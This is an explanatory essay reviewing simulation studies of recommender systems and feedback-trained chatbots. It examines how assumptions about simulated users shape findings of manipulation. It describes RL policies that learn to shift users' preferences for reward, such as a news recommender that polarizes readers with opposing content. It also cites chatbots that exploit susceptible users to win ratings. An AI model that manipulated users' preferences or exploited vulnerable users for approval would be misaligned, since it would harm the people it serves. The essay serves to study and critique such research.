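# How assumptions about simulated users change findings of manipulation

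## What goes into a simulated test for manipulation

A recommender system picks which videos, articles or products a person sees next, and a chatbot picks what to say next. Companies can train both on users' reactions, such as clicks, ratings or a thumbs-up. One method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and comes to favour the actions that brought more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that chooses the next item or message based on what the system has recorded about a user.

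What people read and hear also changes them, so a policy can earn a high reward in two ways. It can learn what a user likes and supply it, or it can make the user easier to please. The second can happen without anyone intending it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace this worry to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who raised it in 2019. Since then, researchers have tested whether training produces policies that do this, mostly on simulated users, which are programs that stand in for people. The results depend heavily on what the researchers wrote into those programs.

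### The parts

A simulated user has a state, usually a few numbers that represent preferences. The state is hidden from the policy, which receives only the user's behavior. A choice model turns the state into behavior. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), preferences *u* and items *x* are both vectors, and the chance that a user picks an item is proportional to exp(β *x·u*) multiplied by how common the item is in the list on offer. Economists call this a conditional logit model. The constant β sets how consistent the user is. Preferences hardly affect the choice when β is near zero, but the user almost always picks the best match when it is high.

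The next component is a preference-update rule, the formula that changes the simulated user's state after each interaction. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe each simulated news reader by the probabilities of clicking on a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing article. When a left-wing reader receives a right-wing article, their rule raises that reader's probability of clicking on left-wing articles.

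The researcher then picks a reward (one point per click, say) and a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much a reward counts in training if it comes one step later. At 0 the policy is myopic, because training counts only the next reward. The policy trains on the simulated users, often for many thousands of sessions, and the researcher then needs a measure to judge whether it manipulates them. At every step, Carroll and colleagues scored the item a user chose by the user's preferences at that moment and by two baselines: the preferences the user started with and those the user would have developed under a recommender that shows random content. A wide gap between the current and baseline scores, added up over all steps, counts against the policy. Both baselines are cautious stand-ins for "no manipulation", so they will also penalize some harmless policies.

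Tests on chatbots have much the same parts, but language models fill several of the roles. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had one language model predict how a given user would rate a reply, and trained another on those ratings. In two of their four kinds of conversation, the chatbot replies only once, so the user has no time to change and there is no preference-update rule. Manipulation can arise through the feedback, because some simulated users give high ratings to replies that harm them. Williams and colleagues call these users "gameable"; a plainer word is "susceptible".

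Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these environments. They measured the outcome with a different language model from the one that gave the reward, because a chatbot might otherwise score well just by learning to satisfy the model that rewarded it. Their main measure is how much more harmfully the chatbot treats susceptible users than other users.

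In this literature, "manipulation" can mean shifting a user's preferences over many steps, or using harmful means to win approval from a user who may not change at all. Assumptions about preference change matter a great deal in recommender studies of the first kind, but hardly at all in single-reply chatbot studies, where findings depend almost entirely on which users are assumed to be susceptible.

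Language models can also play the user of a recommender, and their preferences may then drift even though nobody wrote a rule for it. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users scrolled through a film service that recommended only action and horror. After more than 20 pages, they tended to rate those genres higher. This looks like the human tendency to like what is familiar, but whatever rule produces it is inside the language model, where it is much harder to inspect than a formula. Such drift may also be inconsistent. In *PsyBer-Agent*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that current simulators of this type give realistic short-term responses but miss fatigue, mood and shifting preferences. To fix this, they put explicit hidden states back in.

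### Why not use real people?

The most basic reason to test with simulated users is that nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. Logs record clicks, but not the preferences behind them or how users would have reacted to a policy that never ran. In a simulation, the researcher specifies the preferences and can read them at every step.

To repeat their experiment on real people, Williams and colleagues would have had to deploy successive versions of a chatbot, some of which encourage drug use, and collect ratings from users. They judged this very costly and ethically doubtful. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that outsiders also need the owner's permission to monitor a deployed system, and owners rarely give it when the findings could damage their reputation. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) adds that experiments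 on live platforms have short observation windows, so they may miss effects that take months to appear.

Simulation also lets researchers compare two platforms that differ in only a single line, whereas real platforms differ in many ways at once. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) makes this control its central argument for the method. However, every result depends on assumptions about people that may be false.

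### A two-item user

A model small enough to work through by hand shows how the parts fit together. A recommender has two items, A and B, and one user. Showing A earns 0.5 at every step, whatever has happened before. Showing B earns 0.2 until the user has moved at least halfway towards B, and 0.8 from then on. The user starts at distance 1 from B, so B's reward jumps once the distance has fallen to 0.5. (Read a reward of 0.5 as an even chance of a click.)

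The distance is the hidden state, and the jump from 0.2 to 0.8 is a crude choice model. The preference-update rule has not yet been specified. In the simplest version, the user moves closer each time B is shown, and the size of that move is the user's malleability.

A policy that always shows A serves the user's existing preferences. A policy that always shows B receives 0.3 less reward per step at first, then 0.3 more per step after the halfway point. The manipulation incentive is the second policy's total reward minus the first's, with later rewards discounted, and it can easily be negative. The numbers are invented.

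### Changing users, gaining from it, and learning to do it

Discussions of these tests often conflate three claims: that a policy changes users, that it benefits from changing them, and that training has taught it to change them.

The weakest claim is that a recommender changes its users, and almost any recommender does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally. A policy influences a user if the probability distribution over the paths their preferences could take differs from the distribution under a policy that does nothing. The definition does not require anyone to gain from the influence. In the 2022 recommender study, even the myopic policy shifted users, though less than the far-sighted one. In the two-item world, a recommender that chooses between A and B at random will also move the user towards B if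 showing A does not move them back.

Whether the policy gains from influencing the user depends on the reward, but definitions of an incentive differ in a way that can mislead. Carroll and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, say there is an incentive for influence whenever every optimal policy influences the user, and they deliberately include side effects. Suppose a policy is rewarded only for being unpredictable. The best policy then acts at random, and the random content happens to shift users. Their definition counts this as an incentive, even though the shift itself earned no reward. In the narrower sense, a manipulation incentive is extra reward that comes *through* the change in the user.

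A system may not learn to manipulate even when it has a real incentive to. Carroll and colleagues (2023) list the usual reasons: too little data, training or capacity, or a learning process that settles on a decent but suboptimal solution. The last can happen with the two-item user. Early on, B gives a reward of 0.2 and A gives 0.5, so a learner that tries each a few times may settle on A long before the user gets near halfway.

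Williams and colleagues had a similar result when they trained chatbots to look up to ten steps ahead. Harmful behavior was not significantly higher than with one or two steps. They attributed this to unstable training rather than a missing incentive, which seems right, since in principle a longer view only adds options. Eshuijs and colleagues trained eleven open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that, in a therapy setting, the larger ones exploited susceptible users much less than the smaller ones under the same reward. A safe reply could also score well there, and the larger models mostly found it. In the other two settings, the larger models exploited users more.

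Kasirzadeh and Evans give two definitions that distinguish the last two claims. User tampering is "learnable" for a recommender if the recommender can affect the user's later preferences and doing so raises its expected reward. A recommender "exploits" tampering if its learned policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. A different recommendation in a single possible situation is enough. Learnability is necessary for exploitation but does not guarantee it.

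The second definition suggests training once with the preference-update rule on and once with it off, then comparing the two. This experiment is possible only in a simulation, and it needs some care.

- Training involves chance, so two runs may disagree somewhere even if users never change. One pair of runs proves little.
- A myopic policy that merely keeps up with users who have drifted will also recommend different things from a policy trained on users who cannot drift.
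- The definition can flag good behavior. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a user who clicks on clickbait and then loses trust in the recommendations. A far-sighted policy learns to hold the clickbait back. Had users been unaffected, the same training would have served it every time. The two policies differ, so the recommender "exploits tampering" by being considerate.

The definition is probably best read as a test of whether influence on users shaped the policy. Whether that influence was for the worse is a separate question, which the mathematics can't settle. In one example from the 2024 paper, an AI system turns a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist who then wants more conspiracy content. In another, an AI trainer nudges a tired woman named Diana into exercise that she then welcomes. The two examples have identical states, actions, rewards and transitions, but most people would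 call only the first manipulation. The mathematics also can't settle whether the two-item user is better or worse off near B.

### "It can happen" and "it happens a lot"

Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, distinguish two purposes a simulation can have. In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working physical model of San Francisco Bay to find out what a proposed dam would do. It was useful only because the engineers had calibrated its flows against measurements from the real bay. Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighborhoods resembles no actual city, but realism hardly matters for its purpose, which is to show that one simple preference about neighbors is enough to produce segregation.

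Nearly all findings of manipulation are of Schelling's type. They show that ordinary training produces a policy that manipulates under the conditions simulated. To claim that deployed systems manipulate often, or manipulate many people, researchers need a simulation matched more closely to the real system, like the bay model. They are mostly candid about this difference. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that their experiment shows tampering *can* be exploited and shows less about how it would look in a real system. Carroll and colleagues chose their 2022 setup so that a policy trained by reinforcement learning would act on its incentives, and they warn that not all real settings have that property. That choice is acceptable for showing that manipulation can occur, but it means the experiment can't be used as evidence of how often it does.

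The same assumption can therefore be harmless for a claim that manipulation can occur but decisive for an estimate of how much harm to expect. For example, Williams and colleagues argue that their results carry weight as long as a small fraction of real users plausibly give the kind of feedback they simulate. That is a fair standard for the first claim, but estimating harm would require knowing the actual share of susceptible users and how strongly they react.

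Existence claims can be too easy to establish. If a researcher defines a simulated user who yields more reward after a push, a competent learning algorithm will eventually push. The more interesting question is whether the formula for that user could describe a real person. Null results are limited too, since finding no manipulation in one simulated world is weak evidence about another.

### Wrong numbers and wrong formulas

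Doubt about a simulated user comes in two forms. One is parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values in a formula. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's news simulation, when a left-wing reader receives a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a "polarization factor" that averages above 1. Researchers may not know whether the factor should be 1.01 or 1.2, but they can deal with this by rerunning the experiment across a range of values.

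Structural uncertainty is doubt about the formula itself. Kasirzadeh and Evans base their formula on field evidence that exposure to opposing views can harden people's own. The simulated film viewers in *SimUSER* instead came to prefer what the system kept showing them. If news readers behaved the same way, repeated exposure to right-wing articles would draw left-wing readers to the right, and a policy that used such articles to harden left-wing loyalties would have the opposite effect. No polarization factor above 1 reproduces this case, so testing it requires writing a different rule and training again.

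In 2022, Carroll and colleagues ran one structural check on a method that estimates users' preferences from their choices. They deliberately gave the method a wrong model of how users choose, and its estimates stayed close to the best achievable. This tested the estimation method, not the finding that far-sighted policies shift users. The worse the assumed choice model was, the worse the method predicted users' next choices, so poor predictions can warn researchers that the model is wrong. Researchers could observe this prediction error with real users too, but not the error in the estimated preferences.

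## Two recommender experiments that found manipulation

The 2022 experiment by Carroll and colleagues and the news simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans both produced a policy that steered simulated users towards preferences that earn more reward. Both papers describe these users in enough detail for readers to work out why.

### Preferences as a direction

In the 2022 experiment, a user's preferences and each item are points on a circle, measured in degrees. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between the user's preferences and the item, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 on opposite sides. The recommender shows the user one of six feeds, each a broad mixture of content centred on one direction. The user picks an item from the feed by the logit rule described earlier.

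After each pick the preferences move. Carroll and colleagues adapted an economic model in which people come to hold whatever preferences are convenient for them. A user with current preferences *u* gives each candidate for the next preferences, *u′*, the value

*V*(*u′*) = E[ λ (*x·u*) + (1 − λ)(*x·u′*) ], with λ = 0.9.

Here *x* is an item the user expects to get from the next feed, and E is the average over such items. The chance of adopting *u′* grows exponentially with *V*(*u′*). The user weighs engagement as judged by present preferences (*x·u*) against engagement as judged by the new ones (*x·u′*). The paper's name for λ, "mindset flexibility", is confusing because a higher value gives more weight to present preferences.

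In the formula, *x* is presumably the item the user would pick after adopting *u′*. As printed, *x* comes straight from the expected feed, but then *x·u* would be the same for every candidate *u′* and cancel out, so present preferences would have no effect on the next ones. Reading *x* as the user's pick also fits the results, in which users cluster around the preferences that their picks would match best.

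The recommender has a lot of influence over the simulated users because they expect the next feed to be an exaggerated version of the current one. The simulation cubes the share of each type of content, so a type that is twice as common as another today is eight times as common in the user's forecast. A recommender that fills the feed with one type of content therefore makes a taste for it look very convenient to the user.

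### Two places where users are easier to serve

Users start near 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20. The constant β, which sets how consistently they pick the best match, varies around the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees. Carroll and colleagues made it vary to create an incentive to make users more predictable.

Under the choice formula, a feed aimed exactly at the user gets an average engagement of about 0.74 per step when β is 1 and about 0.89 when β is 4. A recommender that can move its users to 270 degrees therefore gains about 0.15 in engagement at every later step.

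The same map of β also determines how users' preferences drift. Engagement makes a preference convenient, so users drift towards the peaks without any push. Under random feeds they mostly drift to 80 degrees, which is 50 degrees from where they started. The better peak is 140 degrees from their starting point, and they need a recommender to reach it.

Carroll and colleagues trained two policies with identical code except for the discount factor, which was 0 for the myopic policy and 0.99 for the far-sighted one. To speed up training, they also gave both policies running estimates of each user's preferences, computed with the true update rule. No real recommender has that information. The far-sighted policy drove users away from 130 degrees and concentrated them in one region. The myopic policy pushed them the same way, but less.

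### Safe shifts and the penalized policy

Calling a shift bad requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare it with what would happen to a user who can access and process all content and has full control over how their own preferences develop, but nobody can collect data on such people. They instead used the two baselines already described, users' initial preferences and the drift under random feeds, and called these "safe shifts". They admit that the first is very crude.

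They then trained penalized policies, whose reward is the equally weighted sum of three engagement scores, one judged by the user's current preferences and one by each of the two baselines. The results are session totals averaged over 1,000 sessions.

| Policy | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
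| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted policy raised engagement by 31 percent, but it cut engagement as judged by users' initial preferences from 1.99 to −0.08. On average, then, the items users ended up choosing roughly neither matched nor opposed their original tastes. A company that tracked only engagement would see the policy as a clear improvement.

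The penalty worked, but it cut engagement by 30 percent relative to the unpenalized far-sighted policy, to a level below even that of the plain myopic policy. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight. The penalized policy also scored higher by its users' initial preferences (6.21) than by their current ones (5.28), which means that it was partly serving preferences users no longer had. Carroll and colleagues do say that they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences fixed.

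The "natural" baseline also depends on the other assumptions. Random feeds lead users to 80 degrees because the researchers put a peak there. A different map would move the natural destination and change the verdict on every policy.

In deployment nobody would know the true update rule, so Carroll and colleagues also tested a learned substitute. They trained a neural network on 7,500 recorded ten-step sessions to estimate the three scores. For the unpenalized far-sighted policy, the estimated sum was 8.91, while the true sum was 6.33. The estimates still ranked the penalized policy far ahead, so they were good enough to choose between the two policies. But they made the manipulative policy look considerably safer than it was, even though the network had the correct choice model and plenty of varied data.

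Penalizing something a platform can measure directly, such as session length, avoids this estimation problem. In 2026, Livella, Bolis and colleagues proposed a recommender with one module that maximizes engagement and another that discourages excessive sessions. But such a penalty would miss a shift in preferences that happens within sessions of normal length.

### If choices were equally random everywhere

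If β had the same value all around the circle, no region would yield more engagement than another, because the simulation spreads content evenly in every direction and engagement depends only on the angle between user and item. A far-sighted policy would gain nothing by moving users from 130 to 270 degrees. The users' own drift would also lose its direction, because no preference would be more convenient than any other under random feeds.

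Some incentive to manipulate users would probably remain. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues cite the 2022 experiment for the idea that recommenders could gain by making users' behavior more predictable. Behavior can become more predictable because users choose less randomly, given their preferences, or because the recommender can estimate those preferences more accurately. A constant β rules out any gain from less random choices, but a policy could still gain by pulling users to the center of the nearest feed, where their position is known and the feed fits them well.

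This gain would be small. The six feeds are 60 degrees apart, so every user is within 30 degrees of the centre of one. With β at 1, being 30 degrees off lowers engagement by less than 0.04 per step, whereas moving a user from the lower peak to the higher one raises it by about 0.15. Finding that a recommender nudges users a short way towards the nearest feed would also be much less alarming than finding that it moves them nearly halfway round the circle.

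Most of the result therefore depends on the uneven β. Some unevenness is reasonable because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, strong preferences may lead to more engagement than neutral ones, and some tastes have more content available. But the position and height of the peaks are invented, as is the users' starting point. If the users had started at 270 degrees, a policy with the same incentive would have kept them there, and its safe-shift scores would have made it look like good service.

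The authors say they chose the setup so that the system "would act on its incentives to manipulate preferences". A news item from CITRIS, a University of California research institute, did not make this clear when it reported that the study had revealed that some recommender systems "try to manipulate" users' preferences, beliefs, mood and psychological state. The recommenders and users existed only in a simulation, and the users had no mood and no beliefs about anything except the next feed.

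### Five news readers

The world that Kasirzadeh and Evans built is simpler. A recommender chooses 30 times between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and each click earns one point. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click at the last step still counts for about 97 percent of a click at the first. Training used five types of reader, with these starting probabilities of clicking:

| Reader | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
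|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Items from the opposing side make left-wing and right-wing readers more partisan. The polarization factor sets the size of this effect, and Kasirzadeh and Evans drew it at random between 1.01 and 1.10 (1.055 on average). They capped all click probabilities at 0.75, a limit they call arbitrary, so that no reader would end up clicking on everything from their own side.

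Nothing else changes a reader. Items from a reader's own side have no effect, and the centrist never changes. Readers also never get bored and leave, however many unwelcome items they receive.

The recommender was trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the future reward for each action in each situation. Here, a situation is a count of the items shown and clicked so far from each source. Commercial systems would more likely use a version with neural networks. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the plain version because it provably converges to the best policy, whereas a neural network might have settled on a harmless policy even when a manipulative one would have earned more reward. As in the 2022 experiment, this choice removed a common reason why a system fails to act on an incentive.

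The trained policy treats left-wing readers in three phases:

- For roughly the first quarter of the session it profiles them, by testing their reaction to centrist and left-wing items.
- For roughly the second quarter it shows mainly right-wing items, which these readers rarely click on.
- For the remaining half it shows mainly left-wing items, which they now click on more often than before.

Right-wing readers get the same sequence with left and right swapped. The sequence reappeared, with small variations, each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the system. The centrist reader gets a mix of items roughly in proportion to their starting preferences, with no polarizing phase.

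Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested the policy on four readers not used in training, including an extreme left-wing one who clicks on left-wing items with probability 0.5 and on anything else with probability 0.05. The three phases appeared again, which is good evidence that the policy had not just memorized five profiles. The test provides little evidence of broader robustness, though, because the new readers had different tastes but polarized by exactly the same rule.

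### What it costs to polarize a reader

For the strong-left reader, the incentive is simple enough to work out by hand. Left-wing items at every step earn 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Each right-wing item costs 0.3 of a click, because the reader clicks on it with probability 0.1 instead of 0.4. (By coincidence, this is also what item B costs per step at first with the two-item user.)

Suppose it takes *k* right-wing items to bring the reader to the cap of 0.75, and the recommender shows left-wing items from then on. The total is

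0.1*k* + 0.75(30 − *k*) = 22.5 − 0.65*k*,

which beats 12 if *k* is 16 or less. With a cap of 0.5 the total would be 15 − 0.4*k*, and *k* could be at most 7.

At the average factor of 1.055, the reader reaches 0.75 after about 12 right-wing items and 0.5 after about 5. Polarizing the reader therefore gets more clicks under either cap, 2.7 more at 0.75 and 1 more at 0.5, so the finding holds even if the choice of cap is arbitrary.

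These calculations assume that the recommender can identify the type of reader from the start, but it takes about eight steps to do so, which leaves 22. Over those 22 steps, showing only left-wing items earns 8.8 clicks. The best alternative is to show seven right-wing items first, which earns about 9.4. The trained policy shows very close to seven, so the learning algorithm seems to have found the optimum. The reader's click probability ends at about 0.58, well below the cap.

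The recommender gains about 0.6 of a click per session from this, or 7 percent of what the remaining steps would have produced otherwise. With the same eight steps of profiling, polarizing this reader is no longer worthwhile once the average polarization factor drops below about 1.036. That value is within the range from which Kasirzadeh and Evans drew, so a modest change to one parameter could have reversed the finding for this reader.

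### The missing control

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their trained policy with a recommender that picks at random and with a hand-written baseline. The baseline shows random items for the first ten steps, then always recommends from the source with the highest click rate so far. It earned about as much reward as the trained policy. They think this makes the result more worrying, because training repeatedly produced the polarizing policy even though a safer one with similar reward existed.

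The similar totals are what one would expect when the incentive to polarize is real but weak. A third of the baseline's random items are right-wing, and for the strong-left reader these raise the probability of clicking on left-wing items from 0.4 to about 0.48. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that such a policy may polarize a little by chance. In this simulation, a little polarization brings the baseline most of the way to the polarizing policy's total, because even the full polarizing phase adds few clicks. Even a small chance that readers quit after a run of unwelcome items might cancel the incentive.

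Their definition of exploitation requires comparing against the same training with the preference-update rule switched off, and neither comparison does this. They could have switched the rule off by setting the polarization factor to 1, but they report no such run.

The omission probably doesn't matter much here. With the factor at 1, each right-wing item shown to a left-wing reader would lose 0.3 of a click and gain only a little information early on. A method that converges to the best policy probably wouldn't spend a quarter of the session on such items. The centrist is also a partial control, as the only reader whom recommendations can't change and the only one whom the policy doesn't steer. The control is partial because the centrist also has different tastes.

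### A similar world in which polarizing doesn't pay

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis inspired by this experiment, keeps the political setting but changes the rules. Each user has a single belief score between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and the recommender chooses among seven categories of content, from far left to far right. Content close to a user's belief attracts them, and distant content repels them. Users can also lose patience and leave.

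In Sparr's simulation, the chance of a click depends on the distance between the item and the user's belief. An extremist shown extreme items clicks about as often as a moderate shown moderate ones, so the recommender gains nothing by making people more extreme. This removes the incentive behind Kasirzadeh and Evans's earlier result, in which left-wing readers click more often on the best available item once their views have hardened.

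Sparr trained one policy to earn a point for every click. It shifted beliefs only a little on average, and users clicked on 60 percent of its recommendations, compared with 61 percent for a hand-written rule much like the baseline above. Sparr then trained another policy that earned points only for clicks on far-left and far-right items. It drove most users to the two extremes, sometimes by first winning their trust with milder content, and users clicked on 59 percent of its recommendations. A policy in this simulation can therefore learn to polarize users when it is rewarded for doing so, but rewarding all clicks equally gave no incentive to polarize them.

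Sparr changed several things at once, which makes the results hard to compare directly with the original. The sessions ran for up to 500 steps, and the learning method was a neural network with no guarantee of finding the best policy. The system's restraint could therefore in principle be a failure to learn, though the payoff rule makes it unlikely that this is the full explanation.

The click-trained policy wasn't neutral either, since it gathered users into clusters around −0.5 and 0.25. Sparr says one could describe this as increased polarization, although fewer users held extreme views. But the hand-written rule, which cannot learn that its recommendations affect anyone, also moved users into narrow bands of belief. Attraction to nearby content is enough to produce such bands, so they are poor evidence that a policy has learned to exploit its influence.

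## How the preference-update rule changes the result

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) makes a cleaner comparison than Sparr's by changing only the preference-update rule. It compares three rules, each meant to capture an effect that psychologists have studied in people.

### Three rules from psychology

The user's preferences *p* and each item *v* are vectors, and the user's rating of an item is the inner product *p·v* plus some noise. After each item, the preferences move by an amount that depends on the user's malleability, a constant γ between 0 and 1.

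The first effect is mere exposure, the tendency to like what is familiar:

*p*(next) = *p* + γ(*v* − *p*)

With γ at 0.1, the user moves a tenth of the way towards every item they see, whether or not they like it.

Operant conditioning is learning from reward and punishment, as when a rat learns to press a button that releases food. Curmei and colleagues translate it into preferences that follow surprise:

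*p*(next) = *p* + γ|*s*|(sign(*s*)·*v* − *p*)

Here *s* is the surprise. An item that exceeds the user's expectation moves them towards it, and a disappointing item moves them towards its opposite, −*v*. The expectation is an average of past ratings, weighted towards recent ones. The printed formula for *s* subtracts the current rating from this average, which would make a pleasant surprise negative and move the user away from the item. The paper's text describes the opposite, both when it introduces the rule and when it explains the simulations. The sign is therefore probably a misprint, and *s* should be the arctangent of the current rating minus the average.

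Hedonic adaptation is the return to a usual level of satisfaction after good or bad events. If *b* is the user's baseline preferences, the rule is

*p*(next) = *p* + γ(*b* − *p*)

The item does not appear in this formula at all.

The evidence for the psychological effects is better than the evidence for the formulas. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each extra look at a picture of a made-up product raised its attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into the song. Operant conditioning has the weakest evidence of the three effects because, as Curmei and colleagues concede, most of the research is on animals and concerns behavior instead of preferences. Nobody fitted any of the formulas to data from a recommender. Curmei and colleagues do at least discuss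 the psychology, and they fault Carroll and colleagues for using a rule of convenient preferences without asking whether it applies to recommenders.

The mere-exposure formula looks too simple, because a simulated user who follows it never tires of anything. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) cites a meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles, in which liking rose with exposure at first and then fell. In music streaming, *Ex2Vec* (2023) reports the same rise and fall for new albums, while the chance of playing classic rock fell steadily with each exposure. A simulation built on the formula therefore probably overstates what a recommender can gain by repetition.

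People may also rate an item higher after repeated exposure because they have learned that they like it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models users who learn about their own preferences from what they consume. Their evaluations shift and contradict each other much as if the preferences themselves were changing. Under this reading, some of what a simulation records as an induced shift would be users discovering what they like. A policy can still do harm, because narrow exposure can also keep users wrong about what they like.

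### The same recommenders, three outcomes

Curmei and colleagues ran their rules with several simple recommenders, none of which plans ahead. The uniform recommender picks at random from 1,000 items. The greedy one always picks the item with the highest predicted rating. The softmax one picks at random but favors items with high predicted ratings, and a constant β sets how strongly it favors them.

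Under mere exposure, users wander around the center of the item space when the recommender is uniform. The greedy recommender soon repeats a single item, and the user converges on it. Under softmax, the user keeps moving. With a low β, they move quickly but stay near the center, and with a high β, they develop stronger preferences. Moving towards some items also means moving away from others. In *SimUSER*, the simulated film viewers saw only action and horror, and they tended to give very different genres lower ratings.

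None of these recommenders plans ahead, but the formula shows what planning would gain. Once a user's preferences have moved all the way to item *v*, they rate it *v·v*, the squared length of its vector. The vectors differ in length, so a far-sighted policy would steer users toward the item with the longest one, even if they currently prefer other items. Mere exposure therefore creates an incentive to manipulate users whenever some items would end up with higher ratings than others.

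Under the surprise rule, preferences oscillate. A greedy recommender finds an item the user likes, the pleasant surprise strengthens the preference, and the recommender shows the item again. Eventually the user's expectations rise to match the item. A little noise then makes one rating disappointing, the preference weakens, the next rating disappoints more, and the user ends up with almost no preferences. Once expectations have fallen far enough, the cycle starts again with another item. Softmax recommenders produce milder swings, which grow larger and more frequent as β rises. The uniform recommender presumably doesn't cater to any one taste often enough to start such a cycle.

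Curmei and colleagues found no record of these oscillations in the psychological literature, and they acknowledge that the formula may be wrong. A far-sighted policy would probably benefit from managing expectations, for example by holding back the best items, but they did not test such a policy.

With hedonic adaptation alone, users' preferences return to their baseline under every recommender. No policy can influence them, so there is no incentive to try. When combined with either of the other rules, hedonic adaptation limits how far preferences move and biases them towards the baseline. Curmei and colleagues repeated the simulations with recommenders given users' exact preferences, and the patterns stayed much the same. The patterns therefore come from the update rule, not from errors in the system's estimates.

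Models can use different formulas for the same psychological effect. *Ads that Stick* (Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three effects as Curmei and colleagues to decide when to show advertisements. In its model, "operant conditioning" means annoyance at recent ads, and hedonic adaptation means diminishing returns from each further ad. The best schedule spaces ads almost evenly if the annoyance fades quickly, but puts more of them at the very start and the very end if it lasts longer. A recommender trained on these users would therefore learn when to show ads, whereas one trained on the users of Curmei and colleagues would learn which way recommendations shift preferences.

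### A recommender that profits from movement

For users whose preferences never change, softmax gives the best possible trade-off between engagement (the average rating) and diversity (how evenly consumption spreads over the items). Curmei and colleagues designed a "persistent" recommender to outperform softmax. It works like softmax but shows only items in the direction the user's estimated preferences last moved.

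The recommender does worse than softmax with static users, but better on both engagement and diversity with mere-exposure users whose malleability is 0.1. It keeps these users circling through the item space, so they consume a wide range of items and like each region as they reach it. Curmei and colleagues call the recommender "manipulative", in quotation marks, because it achieves diversity by deliberately changing users' preferences.

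The gain clearly comes from the change in the user, because it disappears when the update rule is off. The experiment shows that the gain exists under mere exposure, but the researchers wrote this policy by hand, so it remains unclear whether ordinary training would produce the same gain.

### When users move only towards what they like

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, make the direction of movement depend on the user's reaction. Preferences *p* and items *q* are vectors of length 1, and after each item

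*p*(next) ∝ *p* + η(*p·q*)*q*,

where η is the malleability and the result is rescaled to length 1. If the user likes the item (*p·q* is positive), they move towards it, and the more they like it the further they go. If they dislike it, they move away. Researchers call this biased assimilation, and *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of such models, describes it as a route to polarization, especially in networks where like-minded people cluster.

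To earn high ratings from such a user, the recommender only has to find one item they like a little and keep showing it. Suppose the item is 60 degrees from the user's preferences, so the first rating is 0.5 out of 1, and η is 0.1. The rating reaches 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty. Compared with a perfect match from the start, the recommender loses about 4.5 points in total, however long the session lasts. Even if ratings are noisy and the recommender has no initial information about the user, it can try one of two contrasting items for a while and switch to the other if the ratings come out negative.

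Planning ahead gains very little here. All items have the same length, so every item the user likes yields a reward of 1 in the long run, and steering the user toward a more distant item has no long-run benefit. The closest item is the best choice for a myopic policy and also loses the least reward over time. Comparing a far-sighted policy with a myopic one would therefore suggest no manipulation, even though both would completely reshape the user's preferences. Dean and Morgenstern are more worried about what they call mode collapse, in which all users who start near an item end up with preferences that match it exactly, so the differences between them vanish.

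The paper then changes the goal, rewarding the recommender for keeping users close to their initial preferences. Repeatedly recommending the item closest to those preferences fails because the user still drifts toward it, and the loss grows with every step. A random mix of items can work because items on different sides of the user's preferences pull in different directions, and with the right probabilities the pulls cancel on average. This method needs a rich catalog, knowledge of the initial preferences, and users whose preferences become less malleable over time. If malleability stays constant, the user's preferences never settle.

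### When unwelcome content does the work

Suppose a recommender would gain by making a mildly left-wing reader more firmly left-wing. It should show left-wing items if the simulation assumes mere exposure, but right-wing items under Kasirzadeh and Evans's polarization rule, because only opposing content changes the preferences of their simulated readers.

Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, a left-wing item and its right-wing opposite move the reader by the same amount in the same direction, because replacing *q* with −*q* changes two signs in the formula, and they cancel. But the reader rates the left-wing item positively and the right-wing one negatively, so a policy that maximizes ratings would never choose the right-wing item. Kasirzadeh and Evans's phase of unwelcome right-wing content therefore requires backlash against opposing views to be the only way to move the reader, not just one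 of the ways. An auditor who searched for runs of unwelcome items would catch a policy trained on Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated readers but miss one that exploited mere exposure.

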